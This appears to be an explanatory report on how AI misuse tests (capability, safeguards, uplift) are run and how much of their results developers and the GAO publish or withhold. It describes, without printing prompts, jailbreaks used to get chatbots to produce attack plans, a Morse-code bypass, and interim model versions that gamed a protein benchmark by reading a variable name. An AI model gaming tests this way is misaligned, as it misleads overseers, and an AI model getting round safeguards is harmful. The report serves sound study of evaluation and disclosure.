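# Publishing and Withholding the Results of AI Misuse Tests

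## What is an AI misuse test, and who might see its results?

An AI misuse test, or misuse evaluation, checks whether an AI model can or will help a person do serious harm, such as planning a terrorist attack, making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The companies that build the models run these tests, often before release, and so do government bodies and independent groups. Many of the tests concern cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only the risk that a model adds to what malicious people can already do by other means.

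Citizens, customers and legislators need the results to judge whether a company should release a model and what the law should require of the company. But if a report describes in full how a tester got dangerous help from a model, attackers can learn to do the same. If it leaves out all such detail, readers may have little except the tester's word to rely on.

### Capability, safeguards and uplift

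Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot for mathematics homework, with a rule that it may give hints but never a full solution. A tester could ask three questions about this chatbot.

One question is whether the chatbot can do the mathematics at all. The tester switches off the hints-only rule, sets two hundred problems and marks the answers. This measures capability, which is what a model can do, and how well, under stated conditions. Many capability tests for misuse have the same form. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes VCT, a set of 322 questions from PhD-level virologists that test practical knowledge of virology laboratory work, and LAB-Bench, which has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. A computer can run and mark such tests cheaply and repeat them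 on every new model, but they capture little of the trial and error of a real attempt at misuse.

A tester can also check whether the hints-only rule holds by leaving it on and trying to coax out a finished solution, perhaps by claiming to be a teacher. This measures safeguards, which are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules that developers use to stop a model from helping with harm. In red teaming, people play the attacker to find what they can make a system do. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Red teams also probe models without safeguards, so calling a test red teaming does not specify what it measures. Test results can be scores. For example, Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported "actionable assistance" in roughly 75 percent of responses when an independent group tested chatbots in late 2025.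 The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) that no current system is immune to misuse.

These two measurements are easy to confuse, because a model that fails to answer a dangerous question may lack the knowledge, or may have it and refuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that outside testers can tell the two apart more reliably if they know the developer's standing instructions to the model. NIST suggests testing a model both with and without its safeguards. The difference between inability and refusal matters most for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its users can retrain it to remove the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies, so a good safeguards score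 offers little reassurance if the capability score is high.

A parent would probably ask whether the pupils do any better with the chatbot than without it. To find out, the tester gives two groups of pupils the same problems. Both groups have their textbooks and the web, and one also has the chatbot. The difference between their results measures uplift, the help a model gives beyond what the same person could get without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that in studies of ordinary work the word covers any gain in performance. In AI safety, people who use it are usually asking whether the gain creates a risk.

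Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio for it:

U = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people without it

If pupils solve 40 percent of the problems without the chatbot and 60 percent with it, U is 1.5. A value of 1 means no uplift. If nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made a new kind of act possible for that user. They also want a third condition, in which the model works alone, to show whether people contribute anything or simply pass on the model's output. The ratio is easy to read, but readers also need the two rates behind it, because a rise from 1 percent to 5 percent and a rise from 10 percent to 50 percent both give a U of 5, though the second enables ten times as many additional people to succeed.

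Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so uplift studies on dangerous subjects use substitute tasks. In NIST's example, the model helps a person make a safe biological agent with properties similar to those of a dangerous one. The result is more informative the more closely the safe agent resembles the dangerous one.

People often confuse these measurements in public argument. In a test that GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators bypassed the safeguards of four chatbots and obtained information useful for planning attacks. They made no controlled comparison with ordinary web search, as IBTimes UK noted in *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), so the test provides evidence about safeguards but does not measure uplift.

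### Tests and threat reports

Developers also publish accounts, often called threat reports, of misuse they have detected among their own users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on these company analyses for evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations.

Threat reports are a different kind of evidence from test results. A tester chooses the task, records every prompt and can repeat the whole test. A threat report covers real people with real intentions, but only those the company caught, and nobody knows how many it missed. When an open-weight model runs on a user's own machine, the developer may see nothing. Threat reports also contain different sensitive information, since they concern actual customers and perhaps a police investigation. In its guidance, NIST makes separate recommendations for measuring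 risk and for monitoring and reporting incidents, though it advises developers to check test results against what happens in the world.

### The layers of a result

The results of a misuse test include several things, some of which would help an attacker much more than others. For example, a tester might try to get finished solutions out of the school's chatbot and succeed in 31 of 50 attempts.

| Layer | In the school's case | Who could use it for good | Who could use it for harm |
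|---|---|---|---|
| That the test took place | A tester examined the chatbot in March | Parents and legislators, who can now ask for more | Almost nobody |
| Verdict | The hints-only rule does not hold | Buyers and regulators deciding about the product | An attacker choosing a model |
| Score | 31 successes | Researchers following whether models improve | The same attacker, if it shows which model fails on which subject |
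| Sample size and comparison group | 50 attempts, and the same 50 on last year's version | Anyone judging what the score is worth | Almost nobody |
| Method | Testers posed as teachers for an hour; a mathematician marked the output | Other testers, who can repeat the work | An attacker short of ideas |
| Prompts | The exact words the testers typed | The developer, who can replay them after a repair | An attacker, who can copy them |
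| The model's answers | The finished solutions | Experts checking whether the answers are correct | Anyone who wanted the answers, and who no longer needs the model |
| How testers bypassed the safeguards | The trick that defeated the rule | The developer, and other developers with the same weakness | An attacker with any request, including ones nobody tested |

A verdict on its own is hard to weigh, especially if it is reassuring. One harmful answer proves that a model can produce it, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers, with their time and skill, did not get one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to users who wrote in Morse code, which nobody noticed until after its release, and concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Developers sometimes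 acknowledge this limit in their verdicts. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

Most of the danger in publishing scores comes from breaking them down by both system and hazard. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of eight open-weight systems, shows one way to handle this. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published an overall grade for each system and results for each type of hazard pooled across all eight, but withheld each system's results on individual hazards. Readers can see which systems are weak and which hazards are poorly guarded against, but someone planning a particular crime cannot look up which system would be most useful for it.

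The sample size and the make-up of the comparison group are the layer most useful to honest readers and least useful to anyone else. Suppose that 2 novices in 100 could complete some task unaided. A comparison group of twenty would still contain no successes about two times in three, and a single success among the people with the AI would then make the uplift ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for enough participants to give a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, for instance a U of 5. They also complain that red-team reports rarely include a group without AI. GAO accepted that its 2026 test had too few trials for statistical significance, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Publishing such details poses almost no security risk, and reporting standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)*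 (2025), for chemical and biological tests, exist to get them published.

Deciding who should see a test's methods is harder. NIST wants developers to document each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, as is normal in science. But a good tester tries to draw out the most a model can do, by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or retraining it, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that techniques for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Publishing the test questions can also do harm without any attacker, because later models may be trained on them and then score too well. Bengio and colleagues list this problem as data contamination.

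A model's correct answer to a dangerous question remains useful to an attacker whatever the developer does afterwards, but a bypass technique is useful only while it works. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the bypass may work only until the developer fixes the flaw, so delaying publication can remove much of the danger. NIST advises testers to consider when the developer learns of a flaw and how quickly the developer can fix it. The parameters of an open-weight model are already on other people's computers, so a fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

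### The readers

The widest audience is the public, which can read the public version of a test report or the developer's system card. In a system card, which some companies call a model card, a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release. NIST recommends giving the public as much information about data and methods as a developer can disclose without creating a risk to public safety. Vaccaro and colleagues find that in practice the summaries of red teaming in system cards are terse, with little about method.

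Other researchers may see more, in a restricted version shared only with named or vetted people. MLCommons lets only authorized auditors and researchers see its attack prompts, the systems' responses and the scoring records, under controlled conditions.

A developer that tests its own model holds every layer of the results and decides what everyone else sees. If outsiders run the test, the developer needs the prompts and the bypass to make repairs, and it has an interest in how the public version reads. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when evaluators work inside a company, the developer could see the report before publication and redact specified sensitive content. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

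Other developers are competitors, but they have good reason to want details, since a bypass that works on one model may work on theirs. NIST recommends sharing detailed information on risk management with them, except for classified or highly sensitive material.

Government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can see unreleased models and unpublished results, mostly because developers choose to show them. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says the company "aims" to give the authorities relevant information when a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, and lets the company decide what to include. This dependence on developers limits what the institutes can pass on. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that giving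 detailed results to sister institutes abroad would build trust among them, but that doing so unilaterally could harm relations with the developers.

Finally, officials with security clearance may read classified material, which is protected by a state's secrecy law and can be a crime to disclose. They know things about hostile groups and past plots that no company knows. They do not necessarily know more about the model, though, and even an official with the highest clearance may never have seen the transcripts on a developer's servers. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing the general lessons of risk models widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some argued that the level of detail should also depend on a reader's security clearance or legal mandate, so that different audiences could receive different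 threat models.

A tester can share a detail with more people later but can't take it back from those who have already seen it. MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible, and weighed the worst realistic harm from the material rather than the typical harm. Child-safety experts told it that results for individual systems on child sexual exploitation would help the organizations that respond to such abuse. It now expects to publish those results in future releases, with margins of error.

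## What do AI developers publish about misuse, and what do they leave out?

Most of what the public knows about a developer's own misuse tests comes from its system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the most capable model the company has broadly released, contains far more about biological weapons than about violent extremism.

Before the release, OpenAI promised to give details of its safety testing in the card at launch. It published the card on 3 September 2026, the day the model came out. A list at the top of the card records changes made on 9, 22 and 29 September, including corrected scores for a health test that OpenAI had misconfigured and new caveats about its tests of whether the model respects restrictions. None of the listed changes affects Astra's results on weapons or violence, but anyone who cites a card should note the date they read it.

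### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability and ties safeguards to them. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all of the engineering without a human. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it concentrates its testing on biology and uses those results to set the level for both. The system card therefore gives a level that covers chemical weapons but reports no capability test devoted to them.

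OpenAI hypothesizes that novices struggle most with laboratory work, especially the know-how people gain from seeing experiments fail. Four tests check for this know-how, mostly by asking the model what went wrong in a procedure.

| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
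| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 60 | Experts' most common answer | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The virology questions are the VCT set described earlier, on which 36 virologists averaged 22.1 percent. On three of the tests, OpenAI set the threshold at roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert. On the tacit-knowledge test, the threshold is the score that results from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

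Astra refused some of these questions, so its plain score understates what it knows. OpenAI corrects for this by counting every refusal as a right answer, which gives an upper limit. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks and tested Astra before release, instead drops the refused questions and takes the share of correct answers among the rest. If a is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and r is the share it refused, the two corrected scores are:

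OpenAI: a + r

SecureBio: a ÷ (1 − r)

On the tacit-knowledge test, the plain score, a, is 63.3 percent and the refusal rate, r, works out at 26.7 percent, or about 16 of the 60 questions. OpenAI's method gives 90 percent and SecureBio's would give 86, both above the threshold of 80, while the plain score is well below it. On the other three tests, Astra is on the same side of the threshold under all three scores. So the finding that Astra passed three of the four tests depends on making some correction for refusals, but not on using OpenAI's rather generous method. Readers can check this because OpenAI printed both columns.

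As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, but said that laboratory studies of uplift might later change this conclusion. The card gives no formula for combining the four scores into one verdict, and OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed have become too easy to tell strong models apart. This matters little when the company chooses the more cautious level, but it matters more for the finding that Astra has not reached Critical, because OpenAI relied on that finding to keep its existing level of biological safeguards.

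In the tests for Critical, the model must predict the unpublished results of real experiments. In one, Astra received data on 5,000 variants of a virus used in gene therapy and predicted how well another 1,100 would assemble. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. In another, on mutations of a human protein, it scored 0.40 against 0.60. The remaining two concerned how bat coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.75) and how a virus that infects bacteria evolves (12.58 against 9.40, where lower is better). The last two scores come from a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse as the released model does and did slightly better on both tests.

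Readers can easily check that all four scores fell below their thresholds, but it is much harder to judge whether the thresholds are in the right place. OpenAI acknowledges that setting them is difficult for three of the four tests, and says it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the test on bacterial viruses. It doesn't publish the survey questions or how much the answers varied. Astra scored 0.40 on the protein test, well below the threshold of 0.60, but that result would be less reassuring if several of the experts had proposed a threshold of 0.40.

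The experiments also test dangerous skills only indirectly. A virus that infects bacteria can't hurt a person, so OpenAI has to argue that skill in predicting its evolution indicates skill at more dangerous work. OpenAI uses unpublished data so that a model can't have seen the answers in training, but nobody outside the company can rerun the tests without that data. OpenAI also acknowledges that any such score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

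OpenAI also reported two older tests for Critical one last time before retiring them. One asked models to pick which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. Astra scored 0 percent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6 percent, against a threshold of 30 percent. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some interim versions of the model had worked out how many candidates were correct from the name of a variable in the test software. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this flaw, which nobody could have found from the score. The episode is a good reason to want someone other than the developer to read the transcripts too.

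### The outside tester's results

SecureBio's tests of Astra give readers a partial check on OpenAI's own results. Astra scored 57.8 percent on the VCT questions, the highest score SecureBio had seen. Applying SecureBio's method to OpenAI's figures for the same questions gives a similar score, about 60 percent. In SecureBio's other work, Astra roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens and did worse on a test called WCB (61.6 percent against 67.6). It did better at reproducing biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

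The results on safeguards differ much more. In OpenAI's own test of refusals, Astra responded safely to 99.8 percent of severe biological requests and 97 percent of "dual-use" requests, which could serve research or harm. SecureBio found that a version of Astra with safeguards in place refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and gave substantive answers to the rest.

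These figures are compatible, since the two organisations wrote different requests and may disagree about which ones deserve a refusal. SecureBio had also noted, in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, that answers other than refusals vary a good deal in risk. But the card includes neither set of requests and no breakdown of the ones that got through. A reader who sees only OpenAI's 99.8 percent will get a much more favourable impression than one who sees only SecureBio's 82.9 percent, and even a reader who sees both can't tell which is closer to the truth about dangerous requests.

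SecureBio also reported the first response it had seen earn full marks on a test of evading biological screening. Its experts had doubts about the response's efficiency and reliability, so they left open whether it would work in practice. The card includes the score and these doubts but none of the response. That seems like the right amount to publish, since the public can use the experts' doubts to judge how seriously to take the score.

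### Verdicts by comparison with an earlier model

Anthropic often judges a new model by comparing it with one the company has already assessed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, covers chemical and biological weapons among the tests that Anthropic runs under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It concludes that, overall, the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, similarly describes that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already in general use.

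This is a reasonable way to save work. If a stronger model is already public and its safeguards are adequate, a weaker model with the same safeguards should add little risk. But a ranking of overall ability isn't enough to support the argument. Astra is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol by OpenAI's account, but it did worse on SecureBio's WCB test, so a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger in virology. To check such a verdict, a reader has to compare the two models' scores in the relevant subject and then use the earlier card to judge whether its verdict was sound.

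The comparison must also involve the same safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Readers can use a capability score for the underlying model to help assess both forms, but they can't infer from a good refusal score for Fable that Mythos would also refuse.

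Verdicts also depend on the wording of the threshold, which the company can change. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi objects to one such change in version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. By his account, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could significantly help threat actors in general, and now covers models that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", specifically that of world-leading specialists. He argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to meet, because a model that could greatly help an attacker in some other way would no longer count. He also complains that the system card called the change a clarification, while the policy itself called it a revision.

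If thezvi describes the wording accurately, he is right that the new threshold is narrower. It is still defensible if a shortage of top specialists is what prevents such weapons, though he thinks Anthropic's case for that is weak. Either way, "threshold not crossed" means something different in cards published before and after the change. A company can make such changes much easier to follow by reporting a new model's results against both the old and new thresholds. OpenAI did something similar when it published Astra's results on the two retired tests alongside its results on their replacements.

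### Violent extremism

OpenAI tests for extremism differently, as one category in a benchmark of difficult prompts based on real conversations in which earlier models had not responded well. The score is the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's content policies when the filters and monitors around the model are switched off. OpenAI says Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations.

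In an August update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI listed extremism scores for six earlier models and versions. The scores ranged from 0.906 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.943 for three of the others. The prompts are deliberately hard, so a score of 0.906 doesn't mean the model mishandles one request in ten in ordinary use.

The differences between the scores are also easy to overinterpret. All six scores are consistent with a set of just 53 prompts, on which the models gave 50, 49 or 48 acceptable answers, though a much larger set could produce the same figures. If there are only 53 prompts, the best and worst models differ by two answers, and the 95 percent confidence interval around GPT-5.6 Sol's score runs from about 0.80 to 0.96. When OpenAI later added the smaller GPT-6 Sol to the Astra card, it noted a drop on extremism and described it as not statistically significant. If the set is that small,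 even a fairly serious decline might not be statistically significant. Publishing the number of prompts beside the score would show whether it is.

The Astra card has firmer figures on violence in general. OpenAI collected AI-written prompts designed to get past the safety training of earlier models, and ran them on Astra without its filters. Astra refused to give unsafe help in 98.3 percent of severe cases and 94.7 percent of moderate ones, compared with 48.3 and 21.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by the confidence intervals, each category had about 400 prompts. OpenAI points out that the gap is partly due to the choice of prompts, which were selected because they had worked against the older models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the results are some evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks.

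All of these tests measure safeguards. The card includes no test of how much Astra could help someone plan an attack with conventional weapons if it did not refuse, and no comparison with what the same person could find by web search. On extremism, it has no human baseline, threshold or results from an outside tester.

*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) examines how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover extremism in their model cards and safety frameworks. The article appeared in August with the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 listed extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 included it as a red-teaming scenario, but neither company defined the word. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash had no similar language. Heath found that none of the three companies' safety frameworks treats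 terrorism and violent extremism as a risk area of its own, though OpenAI's mentions terrorists as people who might use CBRN weapons.

The newer OpenAI card fits his description. OpenAI assigned Astra a level in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Extremism is covered elsewhere in the card, among categories such as hate and self-harm. OpenAI's analysis of biological threats includes lone attackers and non-state groups, so the company has thought about terrorists, but mainly as possible users of weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's May card is similar, at least in the areas its summary lists for tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and serious misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

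It matters whether a risk appears in the framework or elsewhere in the card, because the framework obliges the company to act. When Astra reached High in biology, that level required safeguards, an internal report on whether they were good enough, and a decision by the company's leadership. For categories like extremism, OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" that the model must meet but gives no number for it. If the next model scored much lower, a reader couldn't tell whether OpenAI had broken its own rules.

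Heath argues that the companies should treat terrorism as directly as CBRN weapons, because groups already use AI for propaganda, recruitment and attack planning. He recommends regular red-teaming, with both public and private reports. He notes the main objection, that some terrorism scholars consider terrorists' use of AI ad hoc and experimental, and the risk overstated. If they are right, a framework for catastrophic harm can reasonably leave terrorism out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have separate usage policies that ban terrorist use.

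Heath has worked as a red teamer for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a company that works with red-teaming results, so he may benefit from the additional red teaming he recommends. His comparison of the documents is useful whether or not one accepts that recommendation. Uplift tests could inform the dispute about how much AI helps terrorists, but refusal scores can't, because they would be the same whether the refused answers were dangerous or freely available in a library.

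### What OpenAI withholds, and why

OpenAI is fairly open about several things it leaves out. To plan its biological safeguards, it wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, and used them to test whether the safeguards would hold at each stage. It showed the scenarios to selected outside parties for comment but keeps them from the public because they may be information hazards, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. This is probably its easiest omission to defend, because a detailed scenario could give an attacker a plan, while the public mainly needs to know that competent people have checked it. But OpenAI doesn't name the outside parties or summarise their comments in its account of the scenarios.

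The card's section on safeguards is a public version of a longer internal document, the Safeguards Report. OpenAI says the full report has details unsuitable for publication, such as information that attackers could use. The company's Safety Advisory Group and its leadership used the full report to decide that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The public therefore can't read the decisive evidence on the question that matters most to it, whether the model was safe enough to release. Details of how the filters work would help attackers, but that can't be a reason to withhold every page, and OpenAI doesn't list the topics it removed or say whether any of them would change a reader's view of the decision.

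OpenAI withholds some details of its cybersecurity tests because some systems may still be unpatched, a reason that should expire once they are repaired. Its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system with almost no human guidance. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It gained control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI doesn't name the products or describe the methods Astra used. It has reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, but the card gives no date for a fuller account after the repairs.

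OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, a level that requires success against "hardened" systems, meaning those with strong protections. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two companies may have defined "hardened" differently or chosen different targets, but outsiders can't tell without the missing product names and configurations. The omission would be more worrying if the verdict had been reassuring, but OpenAI chose the conclusion that required it to add safeguards and restrict access to its own product.

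OpenAI says even less about successful attacks on its safeguards. Its automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write software exploits, and the company then added countermeasures. The card doesn't include the number of these jailbreaks or a description of the techniques. Four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI doesn't name, found no jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. The internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the company's secret safeguard policies, while the outside organisations mainly saw which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. People with less access tend to find less, so the outside organisations' failure is weaker evidence of safety than a failure by OpenAI's own team would have been.

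Some of the secrecy in the card serves to prevent data contamination rather than to thwart attackers. OpenAI has never published the 60 questions in the tacit-knowledge test it built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and it describes TroubleshootingBench as drawing on procedures that are not available online. Contamination is a good reason to keep questions private, but it would apply to a test on any subject. It also leaves more room for compromise, because an independent examiner could read a sample of the questions and report on their quality without any risk that a model would train on them.

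## What did tests of terrorist misuse publish, and what did they hold back?

Developers' system cards contain little about terrorism with conventional weapons, so most of the public evidence comes from outsiders. *Generating Terror* (2024), an early study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, tested several commercial chatbots on requests a terrorist might make, with and without bypassing the safeguards. In 2026, GAO reported obtaining attack-planning information from four popular chatbots but did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan. The same year, Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their services, ranked more than a hundred models by name.

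### How GAO ran its test

GAO usually reviews the work of government, but it tested commercial chatbots because Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to examine how people could misuse them. GAO carried out the audit between December 2025 and October 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The 61-page report, GAO-27-108814, is dated 16 October, and GAO released it to the public on 18 November.

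Investigators posed as ordinary users, and the companies did not know about the tests. GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid intended to damage the economy. It used survey and web-traffic data to pick the four most widely used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). It randomly assigned two to each scenario and labelled them Platforms A to D.

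GAO assigned the scenarios at random, so it could not favour a company by giving it the easier one. With only two chatbots per scenario, though, a company could still have benefited by chance. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. These labels are imprecise; the GPT-5 series, for instance, includes several models with different safeguards.

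GAO says that its prompts triggered safeguards on all four chatbots and that investigators got past them each time with common techniques. The investigators had a plan on each platform in less than 12 hours, though GAO adds that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Journalists disagreed about the grid scenario. According to GAO's own summary, one grid plan involved a drone and the other firearms, but FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) described both as drone attacks.

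### What "largely viable" means

GAO judged the plans "largely viable" in its report, which IBTimes UK quotes. Investigators had checked the information against other research, visited sites and consulted experts. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said that investigators showed a chatbot's instructions to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate.

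GAO asked whether the information could help someone plan an attack. Its results are good evidence about the instructions, but GAO didn't claim they showed that an attack would succeed. It changed some of its checks for safety reasons and left some instructions untested.

The checks also found mistakes. CBS News reported that one map had roads in the wrong place and that another plan did not account for high walls. According to IBTimes UK, one proposed date did not match a scheduled event.

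Walsh told Cybernews that the grid plans had some problems but that the two chatbots given the explosives scenario were "free of hallucinations". That is hard to reconcile with the wrong date, which seems to have come from one of the explosives plans. FedScoop reports that two of the four plans gave exact dates, and Homeland Security News Wire reports that both explosives plans did. Perhaps Walsh meant only the technical instructions. An attacker could correct a date much more easily than a faulty design, so the mistake barely weakens GAO's conclusion, but the discrepancy is a reason to prefer the written findings to an official's summary in an interview.

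It is less clear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. GAO says in its summary that each platform took less than 12 hours "to generate the attack plans". But MeriTalk reports that investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, and also drew on outside sources and their own experience. If so, the experts who judged the plans viable were assessing the investigators' work as well as the chatbots'.

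Suppose a chatbot supplied eight of a plan's ten necessary steps and an investigator supplied the other two. An expert could correctly call the whole plan viable, even though a user without the investigator's background might never have finished it. OpenAI raised this problem and asked GAO to clarify where the details came from. GAO referred the company to further information in its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

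That reply shows that ChatGPT gave some usable help, which is GAO's main claim, but not how much of the plan came from ChatGPT. GAO could answer OpenAI's question safely with a table that numbers the steps and marks each one "chatbot", "investigator" or "other source", without describing any of them.

### What GAO withheld

GAO published its verdict and much of its method, but withheld the material that would let someone repeat the work.

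| Part of the result | What GAO published | What GAO withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The systems | The names of the four chatbots | Which chatbot produced which plan |
| The method | The scenarios, the random assignment, the checks and the general kinds of bypass technique | The prompts and how investigators used them to bypass the safeguards |
| The answers | A summary of each plan and some of its errors | The "recipes" for the attacks, and at least one detail of placement |
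| The score | Four plans from four chatbots, each in under 12 hours | No overall score withheld, as far as press accounts show |

GAO cited safety as its reason for withholding details. IBTimes UK reported that disclosing the prompts and techniques could help others reproduce the experiments. According to Homeland Security News Wire, GAO withheld the placement detail so that nobody could use the report as a blueprint.

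GAO's concern was that chatbots could turn scattered facts into a plan within hours. If that is the danger, a report that printed the finished plan would save an attacker even those hours. Withholding the recipes is therefore consistent with GAO's finding, even though GAO also wrote that the details were "not novel" and that many of them were on the internet.

The summaries of the plans are a harder case. Press accounts of the report include the kinds of places some plans targeted and several of the suggested preparations. Readers need some detail about the plans, because "information that could assist an attack" might otherwise mean anything from a bus timetable to a working bomb design. But they probably don't need the preparations, because the bomb squad commander's opinion is a better guide to how serious the result was and contains nothing an attacker could copy.

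Walsh told Cybernews that GAO had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research, and compared staying quiet to "putting your head in the sand".

It is still unclear whether a restricted version exists. GAO does issue restricted reports, which have their own section on its website. But the press accounts describe only one 61-page text, and Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* mentions only that GAO would send copies of its report to congressional committees. Anthropic was still asking for more detail in an October letter, so it had apparently not received a full account by then.

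### The missing comparison with web search

Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline without a model and so could not measure uplift. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation.

This reply would be adequate if GAO had claimed only that the safeguards failed. But at the top of its summary, GAO also says that the platforms produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO's tests support "within hours", since each plan took under 12 hours. To support "rather than weeks or months", GAO would need to know how long the same investigators would have taken with a search engine, which it did not test. GAO's full report, as quoted by CBS News, makes another claim about uplift, that chatbots could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

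Both claims may well be true. Chatbots can combine a lot of information quickly, but the size of that advantage matters a great deal for policy. If web search would have taken the investigators three months rather than two days, better safeguards on chatbots would delay an attacker for much longer and give the police far more time to notice something.

GAO could have given the same scenarios to a second group of investigators with web access but no chatbot, and asked the same experts to judge both sets of plans without knowing which group had written them. Publishing how long each group took would have given attackers almost no help.

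### What four successes can show

GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance. Four trials can establish little, even on generous assumptions.

Imagine that the four tests had been repeated trials of one thing, with the same chance of success, p, each time. The chance of four successes in a row is p × p × p × p. The lower end of an exact 95 percent confidence interval is the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5 percent:

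p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.40

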